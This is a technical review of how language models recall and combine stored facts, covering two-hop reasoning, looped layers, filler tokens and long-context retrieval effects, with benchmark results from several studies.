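A higher score can come from better storage, better recall or both. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 may have led an early round of AA-Omniscience on accuracy because its developer used more weights and more computation in pretraining. That could have helped it store more facts, but larger Gemma 3 models also recalled a larger share of the facts they had stored.

On WikiProfile, the share of facts stored barely changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, from 97.5% to 98.1%, while the share known with or without thinking rose from 79.6% to 87.7%. Better recall may therefore explain part of the 17.6-point rise on SimpleQA Verified. But WikiProfile's storage measure was already close to 100%, and the questions on SimpleQA Verified were chosen to be hard, so Gemini 3 Pro may also have stored some facts tested there that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not.

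## Combining two known facts without writing out the steps

A model can recall each of two facts when asked and still fail a question that needs both. It may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, yet give a wrong answer when it has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" straight away. In 2022, Press and others gave this failure a measure, the compositionality gap. It takes the two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-fact questions correctly and counts the share that the model still gets wrong:

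compositionality gap = 1 − (two-hop questions answered correctly, with both single facts also correct) / (all two-hop questions with both single facts correct)

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-hop questions. The model knows both single facts for 600 of them and answers 240 of those correctly, so the gap is 1 − 240/600, or 60%. The gap excludes the other 400 questions because the model doesn't know at least one of the facts, such as who performed a song. If it got 20 of those right by luck, its overall accuracy would be 26%, but that figure mixes missing facts with failures to combine known ones.

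The measure assumes that a model which recalls a fact once will recall it again. A model that recalls each fact 90% of the time would get about 81% of two-hop questions right even if it combined facts perfectly. But researchers found gaps much too wide for unreliable recall to explain, and *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) noted that the gaps did not shrink as models grew.

### Right answers without any combining

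When the gap is calculated, every right answer counts as a success, even if the model didn't combine the two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, so the model may have linked them directly. It could also guess, since the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

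To block these shortcuts, the researchers searched 4.8 billion public documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose first item and answer never appeared together in any of them. They then asked each model these questions with the name taken out ("In the year the person was born..."). If a model still gave the right answer, they dropped the question for that model. They also dropped cases where the model wrote down the bridge entity before answering.

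Suppose 150 of the 240 correct answers in the example above came from shortcuts. Dropping those questions leaves 90 successes out of 450, and the gap rises from 60% to 80%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect, with models appearing to combine facts about three times as often on a similar set of questions without these safeguards. The researchers also checked Press's original questions against one public collection of text. For 85% of the questions, the first item and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This shows that the shortcut was available but doesn't prove that models used it.

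The table shows how often two of the best models of 2024 answered the two-hop question correctly, given that they knew both facts.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The last row is weak evidence about models in general, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. The same two models would have looked good at combining facts if most of the questions had a country as the bridge instead. The country figures are less precise, since they come from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. With thinking, the type of bridge mattered much less, and GPT-4o got 92.8% right overall.

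The rule against guessing is slightly too strict. It drops a question only if the model answered the full version correctly, so a model that properly worked out a popular answer gets no credit, but its wrong answers still count against it. This probably matters little for questions about Nobel Prize winners, who are hard to guess.

The clearest evidence in this study that a model actually combines facts comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published its training text in order. The researchers could confirm that the model had never seen the first item and the answer in the same training sequence. Of the 110 suitable questions for which it learned both single facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. For 12 of those, it learned both single facts before the combination.

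### Invented facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by making up 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on all the individual facts, each worded 30 ways. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, both with and without the steps written out. They then tested the models on the same kind of question about the other 243 chains.

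The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also checked the probability of the right city and found it about the same as for a city picked at random from the other test answers, so these models had not moved even slightly towards the right answer. Similarly, GPT-3 had learned nothing in the reverse direction about the invented celebrities.

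The paper was first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. Its later title makes a weaker claim because, in other experiments, Llama scored above zero when the two facts shared a training document and when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated chains. The shared-document result is only weak evidence that the model combined the facts, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that if "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in the same document, the model can learn to predict one from the other without using Hay.

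Mixing invented and real facts gave stronger evidence. The researchers taught Llama that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favorite programming language, then asked what year that language came out. Llama could have learned about Scala only from pretraining and about Nadia only from fine-tuning, so no document could have linked Nadia to the year. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions without writing out the steps. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it answered roughly 30% of the questions for which it had the facts it needed.

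The same model combines an invented fact with a real one but fails completely to combine two invented ones. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and left it unexplained. Differences in learning rate, training time or paraphrasing did not account for it.

### Finding the bridge entity early enough

A likely reason for the difficulty is how models recall facts. Early layers gather information about the subject, and later layers pick out the requested attribute. A two-hop question requires two such lookups in one pass through the layers, and the second can't start until the first has produced the bridge entity.

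Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced where each answer appears in six Llama and Pythia models. They copied the vector at a chosen word and layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity the vector represents. If the vector at "the performer of Imagine" made the model describe John Lennon, the bridge entity, they counted it as found. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could read the bridge entity from about layer 8 on average, and the final answer from about layer 17 at the end of the question.

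They then looked at questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. The bridge entity was still readable in 41–78% of those cases, depending on the model, so failure to find it explains only some of the errors. The researchers suggest that the bridge entity often appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second lookup. In four of the six models, it appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones, but only by 0.2 to 3 layers on average. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

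Their intervention, which they call back-patching, is more persuasive. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue from there, so that it could use the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. However, finding those layers meant trying many combinations and checking each result against the known answer. The 66% is therefore the share of failures that could be repaired in principle, and a working system would fix fewer.

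The order of the facts across layers can't alone explain Balesni's results. If training put facts in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and the models should have scored around 50%. To ensure this order, Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts only into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts only into layers above them, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer, but it learned to do so only for the training questions.

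The sequence of first lookup, bridge entity, and second lookup may not always hold either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports cases where the final answer becomes readable in earlier layers than the bridge entity does.

### A second fact that the upper layers never learned

Even if the model identifies the bridge entity early enough, its upper layers must also contain information about that entity. Experiments with small models suggest that ordinary training on single facts may not store that information there.

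*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* trained a small model on facts from a random network of entities and relations. The training data included all the individual facts, plus two-hop examples, which combine two facts, made from 95% of them. The model first memorized its training examples. After much more training, it began to answer new two-hop questions, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But it never learned to combine the remaining 5% of facts, which it had seen only on their own. According to Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the lower layers in such a model find the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and the upper layers use it to retrieve the second fact.

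In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an 8-layer model and looked at the two positions in the chain separately. In the table, "combined" facts appeared in two-hop training examples and "alone" facts did not. All the test questions were new. The last two columns are for a modified design, explained below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model | Looped Llama-style model, real facts |
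|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Alone | Combined | Improved late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Combined | Alone | Near chance | 97% | 74% |
| Alone | Alone | Near chance | 84% | 62% |

Success depends on whether the model was trained to use the second fact in a chain. Suppose the training text says only that Hay was born in Showing. The lower layers learn to produce Showing when the input is "Hay", and the upper layers only pass it to the output. If a question asks where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers are used to identify the spouse as Hay, so the upper layers must look up Hay's birthplace, which they never learned to do.

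Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear calculation could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did for single facts, but not for two-hop questions. They then trained the upper layers further on the neglected facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, although this training included no two-hop examples.

This might also explain the puzzle about Nadia and Scala. The fact about Nadia was new, but it came first in the chain. The fact about Scala came second, and it may well have appeared in pretraining texts that describe Scala indirectly. In Balesni's failed experiment, both facts were invented, and the second had never appeared as part of a chain in training. The two cases match the second and fourth rows of the table. However, nobody has checked this in Llama, and the small models were trained on far more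 two-hop examples.

### Why running the layers twice helps

The obvious remedy is to store the second fact in both sets of layers. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis by Johnston and Belrose, which found that a model answering without written steps often has to learn each fact twice. This wastes capacity, and training on a single fact alone does not push the model to store it twice.

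A looped model uses the same layers more than once. If L stands for the lower layers and U for the upper ones, the two designs are:

- **Standard:** answer = U(L(question))
- **Looped:** answer = L(L(question))

In the looped version, the first pass resolves "Russ's spouse" to Hay, and the second pass has access to everything the first had, including where Hay was born, so the model needs to store that fact only once. Back-patching gives an ordinary model a makeshift second pass.

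The second pass works only if the vector for Hay that the first pass produces resembles the input vector for the word "Hay". Balesni and colleagues suspected that ordinary models have a mismatch between the two, and Wang and Sun suspected a similar mismatch for reversed facts. Zhang and colleagues compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It was 0.35 in the standard model and 0.68 in the looped one. Using the same weights for both passes seems to push the model towards one format for both input and output.

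The results in the table are impressive, but the models had only a few layers and received many two-hop examples. Performance also dropped on real facts from Wikidata when the second fact had appeared only on its own. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested how well a looped model transfers its skill to new facts and found that a model may not generalize as expected after going through grokking.

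Changing the training data can also solve the problem without looping. Venuto and Venuto kept a standard 8-layer model but repeated each single fact in the training data with a placeholder in front, so that it occupied the same position as the second fact in a two-hop question. The model then learned to combine even the facts that had no two-hop examples, and the gap closed completely. This worked only if the facts with two-hop examples also appeared in the new format, which apparently helped the model treat both groups alike. When the researchers removed all two-hop examples, the model could not combine any facts. A standard design can therefore work if training gives the upper layers the right practice, at least with 200 entities and a rigid format. It is not obvious what the placeholder would correspond to in ordinary prose.

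### Does pretraining have to combine the facts?

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for plain-English training text that would teach the skill. They took Allen-Zhu and Li's setup of 100,000 invented biographies and gave each person a friend and an enemy, so that they could ask a model, for example, when someone's closest friend was born. They divided the people into two groups. Both had ordinary biographies in five wordings, but only one also had texts that combined facts about two people. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the group with the combined texts, then tested it on the rest of that group and on the other group.

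Without additional text, a GPT-2-style model answered 97% of single questions and about 1% of two-hop questions. Increasing its size from 124 million to 774 million weights made no difference. The researchers then tried nine kinds of additional text.

| Additional pretraining text | People with combined texts | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Combined facts, friend named | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts, friend not named | 54% | 1% |
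| Both, in sentences | 68% | 1% |
| Both, in sentences and in a database-like format | 76% | 1% |

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining data included texts that combine facts about that person. Nothing they tried improved results for people who lacked such texts.

The model may have reached 76% accuracy without much combining of facts. The successful texts leave out the friend's name, as the test questions do, so the model could have learned the friend's birth date as one more fact about the person. The researchers suspect that it learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general skill, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1%. Texts that name the friend, and so spell out the chain, were useless on their own, which also seems to support this explanation.

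The word "must" is too strong as well. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so for the second group neither fact had ever been part of a chain, which is the hardest case in Zhang's table. Karmim and colleagues did not test a new first fact with a practised second one. Zhang's model succeeded in that case, and so did Llama with Nadia and Scala. Karmim and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the second fact needs practice than that both facts do. They also acknowledge that long, natural documents might provide this practice unplanned, since they often mention related facts together.

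### When both facts are in the prompt

If retrieving stored facts were the only obstacle, models should succeed when both facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu tested this in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, using 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt listed three people's birth years, then three more people, each born in the same year as someone already listed. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Choosing one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

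With only these few sentences in the prompt, nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of guessing. The exceptions were the standard transformers with 8 billion weights, which reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. The models could find a year that the prompt stated directly, answering at least 99% of such questions correctly without the unrelated text.

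The failure can't come from facts stored in the wrong layers, because the weights did not need to supply any facts. The models had apparently not learned to use the result of one lookup to begin another. Venuto and Venuto's model had the same problem when it received no two-hop examples.

But these were base models trained on only one trillion tokens of text. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, was trained on about 15 times as much. Balesni and colleagues got above-zero accuracy with the facts in the prompt from the closely related Llama 3 8B, which had also been trained to follow instructions. Much larger models do far better. In tests from January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was given lookup tables for every step, with the problem repeated several times. It answered every two-hop and three-hop problem correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Copying from tables is easier than Allen-Zhu's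 task because the model only has to match names exactly, but the result shows that a model can learn the procedure, and Claude Opus 4.5 is not known to use looped layers.

### Newer models and filler tokens

The January 2026 tests also measured how well models combine facts from their weights. The models had to immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Few documents would connect those two facts, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

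Some prompts included the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer as filler tokens, meaning text with no useful content.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

These accuracies include questions whose underlying facts the model may not know, so missing facts could account for some of the errors, especially in older models. This is probably a minor issue for recent models, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could think first. If Gemini 3 Pro knows the facts equally well, its compositionality gap on these questions is still around 40%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

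The Gemini figures are less certain. Google does not let users turn off the model's thinking, so the test began the model's answer for it and counted any response that returned thinking as wrong. The model could still have done some thinking that went unreported, although near-chance scores on four-hop questions suggest it did not. The questions also came from a few templates, and the results depended on which facts were used. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

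It is odd that counting to 300 helps at all. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the effect in two large models with published weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table gives their accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two elements' atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
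| Last letter of the capital of an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. The filler had to come after the question, because the model can't use earlier filler to work on a question it hasn't read yet.

Brauer and colleagues then examined what the models computed at the dots by converting the internal vectors there into their most likely tokens. When a model added two atomic numbers, the first number appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and their sum just before the answer. To test whether the model used this information, they took two questions that added the same number to different facts and moved the internal data at 100 dots from the first question to the second. In the second question,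 the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th, and the model gave it 13% of the time. The dots therefore contributed to the answer but were not its only source.

When a model got a sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the correct sum was not. The missing sum is expected just before a wrong answer, but the presence of both numbers shows that the model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them.

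With filler, unlike thinking, the model does not write down results it can reread. Each dot passes through the same layers as any other token, so a row of dots gives the model more positions at which to look things up and hold the results, but no extra depth. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that the work at the dots resembled the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions, rather than a written solution. This may be why filler helped Gemini considerably on two-hop and three-hop questions but did not enable any model to solve four-hop questions.

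### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

An informal test in September 2026 found a much larger jump. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that asked for an immediate answer. Four of the prompts required the model to find an airport, the inventor it is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Each of the four described the city that the airport serves in a different way, and each row of the table adds a step.

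| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

From the full set, the tester estimated that Astra can manage about four or five hops, including some fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three. These estimates are rough because one person wrote the prompts, chose the most instructive ones to highlight, and was unsure whether the hop count was off by one. Most prompts had only 20 attempts per model, and the scores don't separate missing facts from failures to combine them. Astra probably did not think first, since OpenAI's system reported no thinking tokens and Astra still failed the harder questions. A difference as large as 100% against 30% is unlikely to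 be chance, even with 20 attempts.

Looped layers would be a natural explanation, since each pass gives a model another chance to look up a fact. A news report shortly before Astra's release said that the model uses them, but OpenAI has not confirmed it and outsiders can't inspect the weights. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either a stack of layers as deep as GPT-4's run twice or a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

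Gemini 3 Pro improved a great deal at two and three hops without any reported change of this kind, so better training data, more weights or more practice with chained facts could have helped Astra too. The experiments on small models make looping a plausible cause of Astra's jump, but testing that would require two models with the same depth and training, only one of which reuses its layers.

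## Position and length effects in long contexts

When a model overlooks a fact in its context, such as the tenant's notice period in a long contract, the failure is not one of recall from the weights. Memorized knowledge can still distort the measurement, because a model may answer correctly from memory without using the document. Researchers therefore either choose facts that no model could have learned in training or ask the same questions again without the document.

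### The dip in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, the 2023 paper that gave the effect its name, Liu and others varied both the length of the context and the position of the answer. In their first task, they gave a model a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search program had picked the others for their relevance to the question. They then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list.

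With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 54% when it was in the tenth and 63% when it was in the last. Accuracy plotted against the answer's position forms a U-shaped curve. The model did slightly better with no passages (56%) than with the answer in the tenth. It probably answered some of the 54% from memory too, in which case the tenth passage helped with fewer than 54% of the questions.

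In the second task, the context was a list of up to 300 pairs of long random strings, and the model was given the first string of one pair and asked for the second. No model could have learned these pairs in training. The question repeated the first string exactly, so the model only had to find it in the list and copy the string paired with it. Several models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, so even in 2023 the dip depended on the model.

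### Why the beginning and the end have an advantage

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so earlier tokens can influence more positions than later ones. This advantage grows over successive layers. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each position spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to. After one layer, the last position contains equal parts of all four tokens. After two layers, it contains 52% from the first token, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from the fourth, because the positions it attends to have already taken in earlier tokens. Real models attend according to content and carry each position's own information forward, so the bias toward early tokens is only a tendency, and training can counteract it.

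Many models develop attention sinks, in which several heads give most of their attention to the first few tokens even though those tokens carry little meaning.

The end of the context has an advantage partly because of how models encode token order. Many use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position. This tends to lower the attention between tokens that are far apart. The question usually comes after the document, so the end of the document is closest to it. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) attributes the dip in the middle to this decay combined with the causal mask.

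Training may also reward attention to both ends. In *Lost in the Middle* (a title that repeats Liu's), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology, using lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's students did. In the other, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words. Every answer in the second task therefore included the final word, but only seven-word answers included the seventh from the end.

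Models trained only to recall whole lists recalled nearly every word but tended to start from the beginning. Models trained only to recall the last few words favored the end. GPT-2 trained on both tasks together recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle, reproducing the U-shaped pattern. Llama still recalled almost everything after the same training, but it now started from either end.

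Salvatore and colleagues then looked for the cause of the preference for the beginning, since the whole-list task gives every word equal importance. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads from left to right, had the same preference, but T5, which can attend in both directions while reading the list, did not. These designs differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal mask. In a more direct experiment, the researchers disrupted the attention sinks. The preference for the beginning disappeared and whole-list recall got worse, but recall of the last few words was unaffected.

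The experiments show that two ordinary demands on memory are enough to produce the U-shaped curve. But the experiments don't establish how often those demands arise in ordinary pretraining text, so the curve could have a different cause in commercial models.

### Why more text can weaken the signal

Length can cause trouble wherever the fact is. An attention head gives every token it can see a score, and softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose the token that the head needs scores *a* points more than each of the others, which all score the same. If there are *N* tokens, the share of attention that goes to the right one is

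share = eᵃ / (eᵃ + N − 1)

| Score advantage | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96% | 69% | 18% | 2% |
| 8 points | 75% | 23% | 3% | 0.3% |

The right token matches the question equally well in every column, but its share shrinks as the number of other tokens grows. To get back to 96% among a million tokens, its advantage would have to rise from 10 points to about 17. The lower row shows that a weaker match loses share sooner. When the context grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the stronger match loses about a quarter of its share and the weaker one loses more than two-thirds.

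A real model has many attention heads in many layers, and training on long texts can teach it to score the right token further above the others. We therefore can't predict a particular model's accuracy from these numbers.

### Information that the model locates but does not use

Lu and others (2024), in *When Transformers Know but Don't Tell*, trained probes on the internal states of open models to predict where in the prompt the needed item was. The probes could often locate it even when the model's answer was wrong. Dilution therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it would cause wrong answers only by keeping the model from finding the fact.

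At least part of the failure must then come after the search. Brauer and colleagues saw something similar when models retrieved two atomic numbers but failed to add them. However, a model might register where the matching pair is in a list without having copied its second string, and a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

### Newer models without the dip

McKinnon tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on the script of the television series *Friends*. The full script is 924,000 words long, which comes to more than the model's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, so he cut it to seven lengths, the longest filling 92% of the limit. He then inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals throughout. In one, Joey says he has signed up for banjo lessons, and the matching question is which instrument he signed up to learn.

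The model answered all 26 questions correctly at every length, with thinking turned off and all the questions given at once. Because the model may well have learned about *Friends* in training, McKinnon also checked whether it could answer without the inserted snippets. When asked about Monica's favorite ice cream without the relevant scene, it replied that the series never establishes it.

Twenty-six questions are too few to detect a small dip in any one run. Seven runs without an error make a large dip very unlikely, although all seven used the same questions. McKinnon suggests that better position encodings and more training on this kind of lookup may have removed the dip, but he did not test either idea. One encoding he names, ALiBi, lowers attention to distant tokens, so it would not obviously improve recall from the middle of the context.

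Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a much larger study, also found no notable difference between positions. It covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The models had to answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text of essays or scientific papers, the "haystack". The study tested eight text lengths and 11 needle positions.

So the dip seems to have disappeared from simple lookups in leading models, but it might still appear in Liu's first task. A search program had picked all of his passages for their relevance to the question, so the model had to distinguish the passage with the answer from other relevant ones. By contrast, McKinnon inserted unrelated facts, and the Chroma researchers reported the result on position for a needle with no deliberately written distractors.

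### Longer texts, near matches and different wording

In the Chroma study, the needle's position made no notable difference to accuracy, but the length of the text did. The researchers changed only the amount of text around the needle and kept the question the same, so a fall in accuracy could not come from a harder question. Accuracy fell as the text grew in every experiment. Chroma makes search databases for AI applications and benefits if customers believe that shorter contexts work better, but it published the code so that others can check the results.

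The fall was steeper when the needle had less in common with the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some more directly than others, and measured how similar each was to the question by turning both into vectors. The better models could answer with any of the needles in short texts, but as the texts grew longer, they failed sooner with the less similar ones. The attention table shows the same pattern, with the weaker match losing its share faster. The researchers didn't look inside the models, so their results don't show that attention was the cause.

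Liu's string lookup and McKinnon's banjo question both let a model search the context for words from the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes most of this word overlap. In one example, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, so this is a two-hop question with one fact in the context and the other in the weights. GPT-4o's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

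The Chroma researchers object that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need such outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests two abilities together. This is a fair criticism of the long-text score, but GPT-4o was almost perfect on the short texts, so it had the knowledge and could apply it. The extra length must have made it harder to find the sentence, to connect it to Helsinki, or both.

Near matches cause a different problem. The Chroma researchers call these distractors. Unlike unrelated filler, they are on the same subject as the question but don't answer it. The researchers wrote four for the question about writing advice. One gave advice from a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gave the classmate's worst advice instead of the best. The needle in this experiment closely matched the question, so models usually found it when there were no distractors.

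Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The drop grew with input length, and some distractors caused a larger drop than others. Softmax could explain why a single sentence matters so much. Suppose that, among 1,000 tokens, the right one scores 10 points above the rest. Its share of attention is 96%, but if one rival scores 9 points above the rest, that share drops to 71%. The rival takes 26%, and the other 998 tokens share the remaining 3%.

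When Claude models failed, they were more likely to state that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but someone relying on a model to read a contract would much rather be told that it found no answer.

The evidence is less clear on whether a needle is harder to find when its subject matches the surrounding text. In essays, models did better with needles about information retrieval than with needles about writing. In scientific papers, the needle's subject made almost no difference. Because the researchers tested only two kinds of text, they drew no general conclusion.

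### Shortening the text without losing the answer

If long texts cause errors, shortening them should help. Some earlier studies tested this by cutting the middle out of a prompt. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, points out that this mixes two effects, since the cut removes irrelevant text but may also remove the answer. The middle may still contain information that models need, even though Liu found that they have trouble using it.

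Arjmandi shortened the same prompts in two ways. One method cut the middle, whatever it contained, while the other cut only text that wasn't needed for the answer. Arjmandi first tried this on BABILong, which scatters short statements about people, rooms and objects through the text of old books and asks questions about those statements. The prompts were up to about 32,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy for the full prompts, averaged over two runs, and for prompts cut to a quarter of their length.

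| Model | Full prompt | Quarter kept, middle cut | Quarter kept, all statements preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 31% | 95% |

Cutting the middle hurt every model because fewer than 1% of these prompts retained the full set of statements, so the models usually lacked part of the evidence. When Arjmandi cut text but kept the statements, the two weaker models, Haiku and Sonnet, improved significantly, while the two stronger ones, Opus and GPT-5.5, stayed about the same. Irrelevant text therefore hurt the weaker models but hardly affected the stronger ones, at least at these lengths.

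The gains for the weaker models may be larger than the table shows, because a quarter of the prompts had no book text and so nothing irrelevant to remove. However, an answer counted only if its first line matched exactly, so some of the low scores could come from badly formatted answers.

The second test, GraphWalks, is a long list of links between points with random names. The model has to start from one point and find those it can reach in a given number of steps, a procedure called breadth-first search (BFS). The score, F1, allows for both missing and extra answers:

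F1 = 2 × correct points listed / (points listed + points that should be listed)

Arjmandi used prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. A model that should list ten points but lists eight, six of them correct, scores 12/18, or 67%. Cutting the middle of the prompt lowered all four models' scores by 35 to 43 percentage points. Removing only links that could not affect the answer made no significant difference, and Sonnet scored about 70% with either all the links or far fewer. Irrelevant links therefore do not explain Sonnet's remaining errors on this test.

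On one test, however, removing irrelevant text lowered Sonnet's score. In MRCR v2, the user makes the same request several times during a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. Sonnet lost 66 points when Arjmandi cut the middle of the conversation, and it still lost 11 when the shortened conversation kept every repeated request and its reply.

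### What persists in late 2026

MRCR v2 and GraphWalks are still used to test the newest models, at lengths close to a million tokens. The MRCR scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and are for the version with eight repeated requests. The GraphWalks scores come from Google DeepMind and are F1 scores on breadth-first search. A dash means the company gave no score for that model.

| Model | MRCR v2, 256,000–512,000 tokens | MRCR v2, 512,000–1 million tokens | GraphWalks, 256,000–1 million tokens |
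|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 96.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 65.0% |

In MRCR, the other seven requests are about as distracting as text can be, because they have the same wording as the right one and differ only in their order. Sol lost almost 18 points when the conversation got longer, and Astra lost fewer than four. Length therefore now has only a small effect on this kind of lookup in at least one leading model. However, OpenAI reports the best result across effort settings, so Astra may have reasoned at length before answering.

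Astra's GraphWalks score is much lower over a similar range of lengths. A model that can pick out one of eight nearly identical requests in half a million tokens probably isn't missing links just because they are in the middle. GraphWalks requires many lookups, each depending on the last, and missing one link can put every point beyond it out of reach. The Chroma researchers also note that a longer prompt contains a larger graph, which makes the search harder. A low score may therefore reflect a harder problem as much as trouble with length.

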